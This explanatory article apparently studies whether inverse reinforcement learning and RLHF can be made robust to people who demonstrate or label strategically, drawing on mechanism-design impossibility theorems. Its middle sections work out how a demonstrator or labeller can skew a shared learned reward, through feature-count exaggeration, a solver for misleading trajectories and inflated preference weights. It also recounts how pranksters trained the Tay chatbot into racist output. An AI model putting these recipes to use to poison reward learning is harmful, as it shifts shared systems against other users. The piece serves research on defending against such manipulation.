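# Can inverse reinforcement learning be made robust to strategic demonstrators? Mechanism design for reward inference

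## What is reward inference, and what would it mean to make it robust to strategic demonstrators?

Reward inference is the problem of working out what a person wants by watching what they do. A navigation company might try it on recorded drives to learn how drivers weigh time against tolls and awkward turns, and a robotics firm might try it on a worker who guides a mechanical arm through a task. The usual method is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2021) describes IRL as inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or observed behaviour. The system that makes the inference, here called the learner, then acts on the result. Its actions affect the people it watched, the demonstrators, and a demonstrator who realises this has a reason to behave differently while the learner is watching. Whether a designer can remove that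 reason is a question for mechanism design, the branch of economics about setting the rules of a decision when the participants hold the relevant information and have their own goals.

### Inferring rewards from behaviour

IRL starts from a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of acting step by step in an uncertain world. An MDP has a set of states (where the car is), a set of actions (turn, go straight), and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after each action. It also has a distribution over starting states, either a fixed number of steps or a discount factor that shrinks later rewards, and a reward function R, which assigns a number to each state or to each pair of state and action. A policy gives the probability of taking each action in each state. A trajectory τ is the sequence of states and actions in one run, and R(τ) is the total reward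 along it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the learner is given R and looks for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. In IRL, the learner is given some trajectories and every part of the MDP except R, and has to infer R.

Reward inference is attractive because people often cannot write R down. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) noted that they could drive competently but could not specify the exact weights that a reward function for good driving should give to following distance, speed and choice of lane. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = w · φ(s), where φ(s) is the list of features of state s and w is the unknown weights. The value of a policy then depends only on its feature counts, which are the average amounts of each feature it accumulates. If two policies have feature counts within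 a distance ε of each other, their values differ by at most ε for any weights whose absolute values sum to no more than 1.

In Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning, the learner looks for a policy whose feature counts match the demonstrator's. That policy does about as well as the demonstrator under the demonstrator's unknown reward function, so the learner does not need the true weights. But the guarantee is relative to the behaviour the learner saw, so if someone demonstrates a route she dislikes, the learner ends up with a route she dislikes about equally.

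Recovering the reward itself is harder. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that a large set of reward functions fits any given behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes every policy optimal. They chose among the candidates with a heuristic, preferring rewards that separate the observed policy as sharply as possible from others. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used a probability model instead. They treated the demonstrator as someone who tends to pick good trajectories and sometimes picks worse ones. When actions have certain effects, the probability of a trajectory is

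P(τ | θ) = exp(θ · f(τ)) / Z(θ)

Here f(τ) contains the feature counts of the trajectory τ, θ contains the weights the learner estimates, and Z(θ) sums the numerator over all possible trajectories so that the probabilities add up to one. Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely.

The learner picks the θ that maximizes the probability of the observed demonstrations. The gradient of the log-likelihood is the observed feature counts minus the counts the model predicts, so the two are equal at the maximum. This is feature matching again, but many distributions over trajectories match the observed counts. The method chooses the one with maximum entropy, which favours no trajectory more than the matching requires.

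Ziebart and colleagues fitted the model to over 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh. On trips held back for testing, its predicted routes shared 79% of their distance with the routes the drivers took, compared with 72% for a model that predicts the fastest route. These drivers had fares to earn and little reason to care what weights a research group fitted to their trips. If the city planned to use the weights to decide which kinds of street to build more of, a driver with a strong opinion about that could take detours to influence the weights.

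None of these methods allows for deliberate detours. They all assume that behaviour reflects the reward the demonstrator gets during the demonstration itself. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the strict version of this assumption "demonstration by expert", meaning that the demonstrator acts optimally as if no robot existed. Abbeel and Ng relax it by letting the expert try to maximise the reward and fall short, and the maximum-entropy model does so by building in noise. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, give the learner an upper bound on how far each demonstrator's behaviour falls short of optimal, and keep every reward function consistent with all the bounds. The bounds are meant to cover limited skill, scarce resources and corrupted data. Such a bound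 would also cover a deliberate detour, if anyone could supply it. But how much a person will give up to mislead the learner depends on what they stand to gain, which depends on what the learner does with the data.

### Types, messages and a thermostat

Two housemates, Ana and Ben, share a thermostat. Each is equally likely to want 18 or 22 degrees, independently of the other, and neither knows what the other wants. Each types in a number, and the thermostat sets the room to the average. A person's discomfort is the square of the gap between the room's temperature and the one they want, so being two degrees off gives a discomfort of 4.

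In mechanism design, the temperature a housemate really wants is called her private type. The number she enters is her message, the temperature of the room is the outcome, and the averaging rule that turns the messages into the outcome is the mechanism.

Suppose Ana wants 18 and expects Ben to be honest. If she types 18, the room ends up at 18 or 20, and her average discomfort is 2. If she types 16, the room ends up at 17 or 19, and her average discomfort is 1. So she exaggerates, and Ben, reasoning the same way, exaggerates too. A Bayes–Nash equilibrium is a set of plans, one for each participant, that specify what to send for each type the participant might have. No participant can do better on average by changing only their own plan, given their type and their beliefs about the others' types. In one such equilibrium of this game, both housemates type 16 when they want 18 and 24 when they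 want 22. If both want 18, the room ends up at 16. Average discomfort is 4, twice what it would be if both were honest.

A dominant strategy is stronger, because it is a participant's best message whatever the others send. Neither housemate has one with the averaging thermostat, since how much each should exaggerate depends on the other's number. If the thermostat accepted only 18 or 22 and tossed a coin when the housemates disagreed, entering their real preference would be a dominant strategy for each, whatever they believed about the other. Economists call a mechanism strategyproof, or dominant-strategy incentive compatible, when honesty is a dominant strategy for everyone. The philosopher Allan Gibbard's term "straightforward" is a little weaker, requiring only that everyone have a dominant strategy, whether or not it is honest.

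By the revelation principle, a designer can reproduce the outcomes of any equilibrium of any mechanism with a direct mechanism, one that just asks people for their types, in which honesty is an equilibrium. The proof is to have the new mechanism apply each person's equilibrium strategy for them. For example, a new thermostat could ask people what temperature they want, turn 18 into 16 and 22 into 24, and then average. Nobody gains by lying to it, because it already exaggerates their requests. Two housemates who both want 18 still get 16, so nobody is better off. The principle does narrow the search for mechanisms, because if no direct mechanism achieves a goal with honesty as an equilibrium, no other mechanism achieves it in equilibrium either. The same argument works for dominant strategies.

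### A demonstration as a message

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, complains that game theory and reinforcement learning keep separate vocabularies for identical mathematical structures. For reward inference the translation goes like this:

| Mechanism design | The thermostat | Reward inference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private type | Temperature a housemate wants | Demonstrator's reward function, R_i |
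| Message | Number typed in | Demonstrated trajectory, τ_i |
| Mechanism | Averaging | The rule g that leads from demonstrations to a policy |
| Outcome | Room temperature | Deployed policy |
| Honest message | The temperature really wanted | What the person would do if no learner were watching |

The translation is imperfect because a demonstration, unlike typing a number, takes effort and has consequences of its own. A driver who makes a detour, for example, arrives late. The proof of the revelation principle assumes that messages involve no such effort or consequences. If a learner asked people for their reward functions instead of watching them, it could simulate the demonstrations they would have given. But people could then lie without having to carry out a distorted demonstration, so lies that were not worthwhile before would become so. An impossibility proof for reported rewards therefore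 need not hold for demonstrations. Positive results for reported rewards do not automatically transfer either, because one trajectory reveals much less than a full reward function.

The formal setting for this problem is the assistance game. In the single-principal version, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a human and a robot act in the same world and both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows it. One form of the game has a learning phase, which includes the demonstration, and a deployment phase, in which the robot acts alone.

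In the paper's example, a person makes two items, each either a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. She values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. When θ = 0.49, she would make two staples if there were no robot, worth 1.02 to her. A robot that saw this would infer that she prefers staples and make 90 more, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, she gives up 0.02, but a robot that takes this as a sign of near-indifference makes 50 of each, worth 50. Over both phases, making one of each is worth 51 to her and making two staples is worth 92(1 − θ), so the two choices are equally good at θ = 41/92. By symmetry, she makes one of each for every θ from 41/92 to 51/92, whereas a demonstrator acting in isolation would do so only at θ = 1/2.

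This person is a strategic demonstrator because she chooses her behaviour partly for its effect on the learner. She shares the robot's goal, so her departure from honest demonstration is teaching, and both sides gain from it. Strategic demonstration becomes a problem when the learner serves several people who want different things.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested an extension to groups with competing objectives and compared it to mechanism design. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) pursued this extension in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, where one robot acts on behalf of N people, each with a private reward function. The rest of this discussion uses the formulation from a second workshop paper with the same main title and year, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*. Each person provides one trajectory, and a rule g maps all N trajectories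 to a trajectory for the learner to follow, possibly with some randomness. The rule covers every step between observing the demonstrations and acting. For example, a designer could run IRL on each person separately, add up the inferred rewards and plan for the total, or pool the demonstrations and fit a single maximum-entropy reward to them. These are different rules, and people may have quite different reasons to give misleading demonstrations under each.

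The learner's aim is a high value of social welfare, which Fickinger and colleagues take to be the sum of everyone's true rewards. (They mention the alternative of maximising the reward of whoever does worst.) Each demonstrator's aim is narrower. Person i chooses τ_i to maximise

β R_i(τ_i) + E R_i(g(τ_i, τ_-i))

The first term is what the demonstrator gets from the demonstration itself, such as a trip to work or packed parcels. In the second term, τ_-i is the other demonstrators' demonstrations, and g(τ_i, τ_-i) is what the learner does after seeing all the demonstrations. She values that behaviour by her own true reward R_i, and E averages over any randomness in g. The demonstration weight β is how much she cares about the direct results of the demonstration relative to the learner's later behaviour.

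At β = 0 the demonstration is a pure message, like the number on the thermostat. The earlier of the two papers uses weights of α for the learning phase and 1 − α for deployment, which is equivalent to setting β = α/(1 − α). Fickinger and colleagues link α to how often each phase happens, so more demonstrations raise it and more actions by the robot lower it. If a driver's one recorded trip shapes a thousand later trips that she takes in a driverless taxi, and each trip matters equally to her, her β would be around 0.001.

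Write h_i for an honest demonstration, one that maximises R_i(τ). Some other trajectory τ′ pays better when

E R_i(g(τ′, τ_-i)) − E R_i(g(h_i, τ_-i)) > β [R_i(h_i) − R_i(τ′)]

The left side is what she gains in deployment by misleading the learner, and the right side is what she loses by giving the misleading demonstration. A designer can change either. Changing g can shrink the gain, and collecting demonstrations where they matter to the people giving them increases the loss. Fickinger and colleagues call a mechanism collegial when that loss is large enough to keep people honest.

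The same trade-off appears in research on classifiers that people try to game. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025) defines a person's utility as the value of the classifier's decision minus the cost of altering the features it sees. As in reward inference, the designer commits to a public rule before anyone responds. But in the setting Podimata reviews, the classifier is meant to predict a fact about each loan applicant, such as creditworthiness, and each applicant gets a separate decision. In reward inference, the facts are what the participants want, and a single policy applies to all of them, so one person's exaggeration affects everyone else.

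### Error, bias and malice

We can sort the possible explanations for odd behaviour in a demonstration by asking whether the person would have acted differently if the learner had used another rule g.

A noisy demonstrator misses the turn whatever anyone plans to do with the recording. His misses tend to average out over enough trips, and the maximum-entropy likelihood allows for them. A biased demonstrator errs in a consistent direction. Someone who gives too much weight to the next five minutes does so on every trip, so more data only makes the learner more confident in the wrong reward. His behaviour does not respond to g either, so a researcher who understands the bias can in principle model it once and correct for it. This is less reliable with a strategic demonstrator, because the correction changes g, and she will choose her behaviour again once she learns of the change.

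Malicious demonstrators also respond to g, which makes them harder to distinguish from strategic ones. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned to converse from the tweets people sent it, and within 24 hours pranksters had trained it to make racist remarks. Fickinger and colleagues interpret this partly as exaggeration, in which users sent extreme inputs to shift a compromise in their favor. They also observe that the pranksters wanted offensive entertainment. If so, the tweets reflected something the senders really wanted, but few designers would count that wish as part of social welfare. Incentives that can stop someone from overstating a legitimate wish are much less effective on someone whose true reward is the damage. In that case, the designer has to decide whose rewards count, or cap how far any one participant can move the result.

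In practice, only some of the people who supply data are strategic. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that labellers in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) may be inattentive, strategic or ideologically motivated. RLHF is a related technique that trains a system on a reward learned from people's comparisons of its outputs. "Strategic" can also describe how the learner uses the reward. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026), for example, concerns a learner that infers rewards from approximately optimal agents so that it can make good decisions in later games. The paper is not mainly about demonstrators who try to mislead the learner.

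### The question, stated exactly

The problem starts with a fixed MDP without its reward, a fixed number of people N, a fixed demonstration weight β, and a fixed set of nonnegative reward functions that people might hold. The designer announces a rule g, and then everyone demonstrates. Two conditions must hold.

The first requirement is that, for every person i, every reward function R_i in the set and every combination of other people's demonstrations τ_-i, an honest demonstration h_i maximises β R_i(τ_i) + E R_i(g(τ_i, τ_-i)). This makes honesty a dominant strategy. A weaker version would require only a Bayes–Nash equilibrium, in which honesty is best on average given each person's beliefs about the others, provided the others are also honest.

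The second concerns welfare. When everyone demonstrates honestly, the sum of true rewards from the deployed policy must come close to the best available sum. The usual yardstick is distortion, the worst case over all the reward functions people might hold of

max_τ Σ R_i(τ) / E Σ R_i(g(h_1, …, h_N))

A distortion of 1 means the learner always finds a best trajectory for the group. A distortion of 2 means in the worst case the group gets half of what it could have had.

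The honesty condition is easy to meet on its own. A learner that ignores every demonstration and always follows the same trajectory gives nobody a reason to mislead it, but its distortion is unbounded, since that trajectory may be worth nothing to anyone. A designer who cared only about welfare and could count on honesty would infer the rewards as well as the demonstrations allow and maximise their sum, but that rule gives people a reason to exaggerate. Meeting both conditions at once is hard. By Gibbard's theorem, a result from voting theory, very few rules meet even the honesty condition at β = 0. Fickinger and colleagues found ways around the theorem for larger β, but still described the general problem of preventing manipulation as open. The question is which demonstration weights and sets of reward functions allow a rule g that makes honest demonstration each person's best choice whatever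 the others do, and keeps social welfare within a small factor of its maximum.

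## How can a demonstrator steer what is inferred, and why would one do so?

A strategic demonstrator may want to make herself better understood, or to shift a shared policy towards what she wants at other people's expense. Her behaviour can look much the same in both cases, and the formulas that describe it are nearly identical.

### Teaching a learner that shares the goal

The person who values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51 makes one of each because of what the robot will conclude. If the robot starts by treating every θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and assumes that she acts as if the robot did not exist, it can conclude from two staples only that θ is below 1/2, so its average estimate is 1/4. If she makes one of each, it concludes that θ is exactly 1/2, since an expert acting alone would do that only if she were indifferent. The first estimate misses the true value by 0.24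 and the second by 0.01. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot does best in deployment by maximising reward for its average estimate of θ, so she benefits from making that average more accurate.

The general result comes from following a chain of best replies. Suppose a person demonstrates as an expert acting in isolation. The robot's best reply is to run ordinary IRL and act on the result. But in some games, the person's best reply to that robot differs from the expert demonstration. A person who knows how the robot learns can therefore have a reason to break the assumption that makes IRL the right method. For example, making a cup of coffee the quickest way is a poor lesson, because the robot never learns where the spare supplies are or what to do about a pot left on the hot plate.

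Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tried this on a larger problem. A simulated person drives a robot around a grid for the first half of the available time, and then the robot starts from a random position and acts alone. The person picks the trajectory τ that maximises

θ · f(τ) − η ‖f_θ − f(τ)‖²

Here f_θ contains the feature counts that someone with weights θ would produce on average, and η sets how much reward the demonstrator will give up to match them more closely. On one map with two areas of high reward, a demonstrator who only maximises her own reward goes to the better area and stays there, so the learner finds out little beyond where the best spot is. The instructive demonstrator visits both areas, and the learner's estimate is much closer to the true reward.

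They repeated the comparison over 500 randomly drawn reward functions, with 3 or 10 features and a maximum-entropy learner. The instructive demonstrations led to significantly lower regret, which is the reward the robot loses by acting on its estimate of the reward function instead of the true one.

How much a demonstrator can teach also depends on how the learner models her. In the maximum-entropy method, a setting controls how close to optimal the learner assumes people are. At zero, the learner treats behaviour as random and learns nothing from it. At very high values, it expects many different reward functions to produce the same best trajectory, so the demonstrator cannot show which one is hers. Regret was lowest at intermediate values.

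Those demonstrators were programs, but people seem to do something similar. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026; first presented in 2016) distinguishes people who are deliberately showing a task from people who are just doing it. In two experiments, participants who were teaching changed their behaviour in ways that fitted a Bayesian model of teaching by demonstration. Standard IRL algorithms also learned better from showing than from doing, even though they assume that the demonstrator is just doing the task.

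The honesty condition stated earlier fails in the paperclip example, and that failure is desirable. Enforcing honesty there would reduce the person's total reward by 4.08 over the two phases and benefit nobody. For one person, or for a group that agrees, "no deviation" is therefore the wrong goal. A designer has reason to prevent only deviation that benefits the demonstrator at someone else's expense. But the learner observes only the trajectory, and a detour meant to inform can look just like one meant to mislead.

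### Pulling an average towards oneself

Now suppose that N people with conflicting wishes each give one demonstration to a learner that pools them and fits a single maximum-entropy reward. The log-likelihood now has one term for each person, so the feature matching described earlier applies to the average of their counts. With E_θ[f(τ)] for the counts that the model predicts, the condition is

E_θ[f(τ)] = (1/N) Σ_i f(τ_i)

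So the learner reproduces the average of the demonstrators' feature counts, regardless of why they chose those counts. This works like the averaging thermostat, but with a separate average for each feature.

Let f_i* be person i's ideal, the feature counts of the policy she would like the learner to follow. She wants the average to equal f_i*, and the other people's counts are out of her hands. Solving for her own counts gives

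f(τ_i) = N f_i* − Σ_{j≠i} f(τ_j)

Fickinger and colleagues derive the demonstrator's target as N times her own ideal minus the total of the others' demonstrations, which equals f_i* + Σ_{j≠i} (f_i* − f(τ_j)). She overshoots her ideal by the sum of the gaps between it and each other person's demonstration.

With a single demonstrator (N = 1), the target is her own ideal. If she also cares about the reward she collects while demonstrating, her objective in Fickinger and colleagues' model is β θ · f(τ) minus the squared distance to the target. This is the teaching rule above with η = 1/β. Teaching becomes manipulation when the average also includes people with other ideals.

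Here is a worked case. Three neighbours teach a robot how long to water a shared lawn, each by watering it once with a hose. The only feature is the number of minutes, and their ideals are 2, 4 and 9. Discomfort is again the squared gap, as with the thermostat. (A reward strictly proportional to minutes would make everyone want either no water or as much as possible. The example simplifies by giving people ideals in between, but the average works the same way wherever the ideals come from.)

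If all three are honest, the robot waters for 5 minutes. The neighbour who wants 4 can get it by watering for 3 × 4 − (2 + 9) = 1 minute, which makes the average (2 + 1 + 9)/3 = 4. Her discomfort falls from 1 to 0. Discomfort also falls for the neighbour who wants 2, from 9 to 4, but it rises from 16 to 25 for the one who wants 9. Total discomfort rises from 26 to 29.

The other two can exaggerate too. The neighbour who wants 2 would need to water for 6 − 13 = −7 minutes, which is impossible, so the best she can do is not water at all. That lowers the average from 5 to about 4.3. The neighbour who wants 9 can get it by watering for 27 − 6 = 21 minutes, if he is willing to spend that long.

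If all three exaggerate, the result depends on the limits. With no upper limit, they settle at 0, 0 and 27 minutes, and the robot waters for 9. If the tap shuts off after 10 minutes, they settle at 0, 2 and 10, and the robot waters for 4. That is also the median of the honest demonstrations, so a median rule would have given the same result without any exaggeration. In each case, nobody can gain by changing only their own demonstration. Who gets their way depends less on how strongly anyone feels than on who has room to exaggerate.

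One demonstrator in a large group can move the average very little. If she is one of a thousand and the others are on average one unit away from her ideal, she would have to overshoot it by 999 units to bring the average there, and few trajectories could contain that much of anything. The most she can move the average is the range of possible counts divided by N, the number of demonstrators. This limit gives some protection against a lone manipulator but much less against a faction, whose members can each add a small shift in the same direction without coordinating.

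### Finding the best misleading trajectory

The manipulator only has to subtract when there is one feature, but with several she needs a single trajectory that comes close to the target on all of them, and the map limits which combinations she can reach. Trying every trajectory is impractical, because four possible moves at each of 40 steps give about 10²⁴ sequences.

Fickinger and colleagues avoid the search by changing the unknowns. Instead of a trajectory, they look for an occupancy measure ρ_t(s, a), the probability that the demonstrator is in state s and takes action a at step t. Feature counts are a weighted sum of these probabilities, so the problem becomes

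minimise ‖ Σ ρ_t(s, a) φ(s) − target ‖²

subject to two sets of constraints. At step 0, the probabilities must match the distribution over starting states. After that, the probability of being in a state must equal the probability that flows into it from the step before. The constraints are all linear and the quantity to minimise is a squared distance, which makes this a constrained least-squares problem that standard methods solve in polynomial time. On a grid of 30 squares, with four moves and 40 steps, it has 4,800 unknowns.

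Computational difficulty does not prevent a demonstrator from manipulating feature matching. Voting theorists have long hoped that such difficulty might protect, in practice, rules that people can manipulate in principle.

The least-squares solution is not quite a best response, though, and the earlier of the two papers by Fickinger and colleagues calls its solver heuristic. The solution is a set of probabilities, and a single trajectory may not reproduce fractional counts. Distance between feature counts is also only a proxy for reward, since it weights an error in a feature the demonstrator is indifferent to as heavily as an error in one she values highly. And the matching property holds for the maximum-entropy distribution over trajectories, but their learner then follows a policy that optimises the inferred reward, and that policy can have different counts. The polynomial-time result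 therefore shows that good manipulations can be computed efficiently, but it is weaker evidence about the best one.

The earlier paper tests the solver on a 5-by-6 grid with three features and 40 steps. Two simulated people give one trajectory each. The second, whose weights are (0.9, 1, 0), looks for her best response, counting the reward from both her own demonstration and the robot's later behaviour. Her honest trajectory was already her best response when the first person's weights were (1, 0, 0), but the solver found a better one when they were (0, 0, 1).

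This is probably because, in the first pairing, the other person demonstrates collecting a feature that she values almost as much as her favourite, so she loses little from the compromise and would give up more reward by misleading the robot than she would gain. In the second pairing, the other person's demonstration leads the robot towards something worthless to her.

In the later paper, Fickinger and colleagues keep the first person honest and compare how the robot behaves when the second person is honest and when she is strategic. Her best trajectory differed from the one she would have chosen alone and depended on what the other person did. The solver found it very quickly. Social welfare was significantly higher once they raised the demonstration weight enough to make her honest again. The experiments cover only a few chosen pairings on a small grid, and a computer worked out the manipulation.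 They show that misleading a maximum-entropy learner sometimes benefits the demonstrator and sometimes doesn't, but they don't show how often either happens.

### Exaggeration in comparison labels

In RLHF, a misleading comparison label takes no more effort than an honest one, so results about these labels don't automatically hold for demonstrations, although the exaggeration takes a similar form.

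The standard model of labelling, Bradley–Terry, treats choices as noisy, so a labeller picks output A over output B with probability exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))), where r is her reward. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) lets each labeller answer as if her reward weights differed from her real ones. With enough data, the learner recovers the pretended weights.

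One of their examples has two labellers and two options. Option a has features (1/2, 1/2) and option b has features (3/4, 0). Labeller 1 cares only about the first feature and labeller 2 only about the second. The learner uses Pessimistic Social Welfare, which maximises a cautious estimate of total reward.

| | Option a | Option b |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labeller 1's true reward, weights (1, 0) | 1/2 | 3/4 |
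| Labeller 2's true reward, weights (0, 1) | 1/2 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1 | 3/4 |
| Total if labeller 1 pretends to have weights (1, −1) | 1/2 | 3/4 |

The learner picks option a when both labellers are honest. If labeller 1 pretends to dislike the feature that labeller 2 likes, the learner picks option b, and labeller 1 gets 3/4 instead of 1/2 while labeller 2 gets nothing.

The same lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the reward of the worst-off labeller and so gives labellers a reason to look worse off than they are. Suppose labeller 2's weights are now (1/2, 1/2). Honest labels again lead to a, which gives both labellers 1/2. If labeller 1 pretends her weights are (1, −1), she seems to get 0 from a, so the learner switches to b.

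Kleine Buening and colleagues also show how much damage one labeller can do. To illustrate their construction with numbers, suppose ten labellers each put a weight of 0.1 on the first of three features and no weight on the others. An eleventh puts a weight of 1 on the second feature and none on the others. Option a has 0.9999 of the first feature and nothing else. Option b has 0.01 of the second feature and 0.99995 of the third, which nobody values.

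Honest labels lead to a, for a total reward of 0.9999, and the eleventh labeller gets nothing. If she answers as if she cared only about the third feature, with a weight of 1, option b seems to be worth 0.99995, just ahead of a, and the learner chooses it. She gains 0.01. The group's total falls from 0.9999 to 0.01. (The paper defines welfare as an average, although this proof adds the rewards up. The group loses 99% of it either way.)

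This is a contrived worst case. It requires an irrelevant feature that happens to accompany the manipulator's favourite option, and ten people with mild preferences facing one who can claim a strong preference. A learner that rescaled everyone's weights to the same strength would choose option a by about ten to one, but it would also ignore real differences in how much people care.

In all these examples the manipulator can exaggerate too much. The neighbour who wants 4 minutes of watering would do worse by watering for 0 minutes than for 1. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes a case without this limit, in which RLHF pools everyone's labels anonymously and fits one reward. A labeller whose true weights are θ always gains by answering as if they were νθ for some ν greater than 1. A larger ν is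 always better, so she has no best report.

Their proof assumes that rewards are linear in known features and that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model. It also assumes that training and deployment use the same distribution of queries and that each labeller supplies the same share of the labels on every query. The deployed model samples its answers with the probabilities its learned reward implies.

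The effect arises because noisy labels carry information about how strongly a labeller prefers one option to another. Suppose a labeller mildly prefers A to B, picks A 60% of the time, and supplies a tenth of the labels. If she doubles her weights, she picks A 69% of the time, and if she multiplies them by ten, 98%. If this is the only query, the deployed model's frequency of choosing A rises by 0.9 percentage points when she doubles her weights and by 3.8 when she multiplies them by ten. Any such exaggeration raises the frequency, but her share of the labels limits the rise to 4 points, which is what she would get by choosing A every time.

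If everyone always picked the option they preferred, their choices would not show how strongly they preferred it, so they could not exaggerate that strength. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the rule becomes strategyproof in that limit, provided the deployed model compromises by answering at random. Labellers can still gain in other ways if the learner always takes the option with the highest total reward, as in Kleine Buening and colleagues' first example.

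### What the manipulator has to know

To hit the feature-matching target, a demonstrator has to know that the learner averages feature counts, which features it counts, how many people are demonstrating, and the sum of the others' counts. She also has to know the map well enough to plan a trajectory. A designer could make this harder by keeping the rule secret, but that would also hinder people who want to teach, since they too have to anticipate how the learner will interpret their demonstrations.

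The other demonstrators' total is the hardest thing to find out. Fickinger and colleagues' solver takes the other trajectories as given, which suits someone who demonstrates last and has watched the rest, but anyone else has to guess those trajectories.

Even a rough guess can help her, however. Suppose she believes that the others' counts add up to S′, but the true sum is S. She demonstrates N f* − S′, and if she can reach that target, the average is f* + (S − S′)/N, which misses her ideal by her error divided by N. An honest demonstration is what she would give if she guessed that the others, on average, want exactly what she wants. Exaggeration therefore beats honesty whenever her actual guess is closer to the truth than that one.

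For the neighbour who wants 4 minutes, the others' true total is 11, and watering honestly is equivalent to guessing 8. Any guess from 9 to 13 brings the average closer to 4 minutes than honesty would, so she needs to know little more than that the others want more water than she does. If she wrongly thinks they want less, she exaggerates by watering for more than 4 minutes and pushes the average further from her ideal.

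She also has to allow for other people's exaggeration. With the tap that shuts off after 10 minutes, the correction is small: the other two settle at a total of 10 minutes instead of 11, so she should water for 2 minutes instead of 1. Without the limit, their total is 27, and a plan based on their honest ideals would be far off.

The labelling examples vary just as much in what the labeller needs to know. In the two-option case, labeller 1 needs to know that b is available and that labeller 2's liking for the second feature is preventing it from being chosen. Reporting any weight below −1/2 on that feature would then work. The eleventh labeller needs far better information. She has to find a feature that nobody cares about, notice that her favourite option has a lot of it, and expect her claim to narrowly outweigh ten other people's preferences.

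Under the anonymous RLHF that Wojtowicz and colleagues analyse, a labeller can steer what is inferred without knowing anything about the other labellers, not even how many there are. Field evidence would have to show whether real labellers do this, but it would take little calculation. A labeller who always picks her favourite, perhaps only because she likes to be consistent, already gets about as much as she could by lying.

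## What do the impossibility theorems rule out?

Feature matching and the RLHF methods described so far all give somebody a reason to exaggerate. Theorems from the 1970s show that few alternatives avoid this problem if people can send any message without effort or penalty and may rank the outcomes in any order.

### Dictators, pairs and lotteries

Suppose a learner watches five drivers and then follows the route demonstrated most often, breaking ties alphabetically. Two drivers demonstrate the coast road, two the hill road and one the motorway, so the learner takes the coast road. If the motorway driver likes the hill road second best and the coast road least, she does better by demonstrating the hill road, which then wins by three to two. With only two routes, she could never gain by demonstrating the one she likes less, because that could only help it win.

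Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that no other way of counting solves the problem. *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) states the result, now called the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, precisely. The theorem covers any rule that picks a single outcome from people's rankings without using chance, and it assumes that people may hold any ranking of the outcomes. Under every such rule, either someone can sometimes gain by misreporting her ranking, or the rule is dictatorial, meaning that one fixed person always gets her favourite among the possible outcomes, or the rule never produces more than two different outcomes.

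Allowing chance makes more strategyproof rules possible. Gibbard considered rules that turn rankings into a probability for each outcome. A rule is unilateral if only one person's ballot can affect the result. Dictatorships are unilateral, and so is a rule that tosses a coin between one fixed person's top two choices. A rule is duple if only two fixed outcomes can ever win. Gibbard proved that every strategyproof rule of this kind is a probability mixture of unilateral and duple rules, which is equivalent to picking one of those rules at random, with preset probabilities, and applying it.

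His own examples are choosing the top-ranked alternative on a randomly drawn ballot, and holding a majority vote between two randomly drawn alternatives. Nobody can gain by lying under either rule, but he called both unattractive. If a designer with at least three alternatives also requires that an outcome never win when everyone prefers some other outcome, she can only choose a dictator at random. If she requires that there never be another lottery that everyone prefers to the one the rule produces, she must use a single fixed dictator.

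These results concern ballots, not demonstrations. *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (Gibbard, 1978) extends them to game forms. A game form is any rule that assigns a lottery over outcomes to each combination of the players' strategies, whatever those strategies are. Suppose there are finitely many players, strategies and outcomes, and every player has a dominant strategy whatever her utilities. Then the game form is again a mixture of unilateral and duple ones, at least on a set of strategies that includes a dominant one for every utility function.

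### From ballots to trajectories

Fickinger and colleagues apply this result to demonstrations. A finite MDP with a fixed number of steps has finitely many trajectories, so demonstrations can serve as the strategies, the learner's possible trajectories as outcomes, and the rule g as the game form. The result covers the case β = 0.

A straightforward mechanism must therefore be a mixture of two kinds of rule. Under a duple rule, the learner only ever follows one of two trajectories, as when its designer picks two routes before anyone drives and lets the majority choose between them. Under a unilateral rule, one person chooses from a fixed set of lotteries over trajectories, as when the learner copies driver 7 and ignores everyone else. Fickinger and colleagues conclude that no acceptable mechanism is straightforward in this setting.

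Their earlier paper has a version for rules without chance, which rules out all but dictatorships and rules with two possible trajectories. Fickinger and colleagues state that version for demonstrators who put little enough weight on the demonstration phase. They also point out that when the task has no states and people's rewards depend only on the action, demonstrating is voting, except that the voters receive a reward as they vote.

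### The price of strategyproof labelling

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k labellers, the policy from any strategyproof RLHF method can achieve as little as 1/k of the best available welfare, and that more data does not help. This result limits welfare directly, whereas a theorem that only rules out procedures with attractive properties does not.

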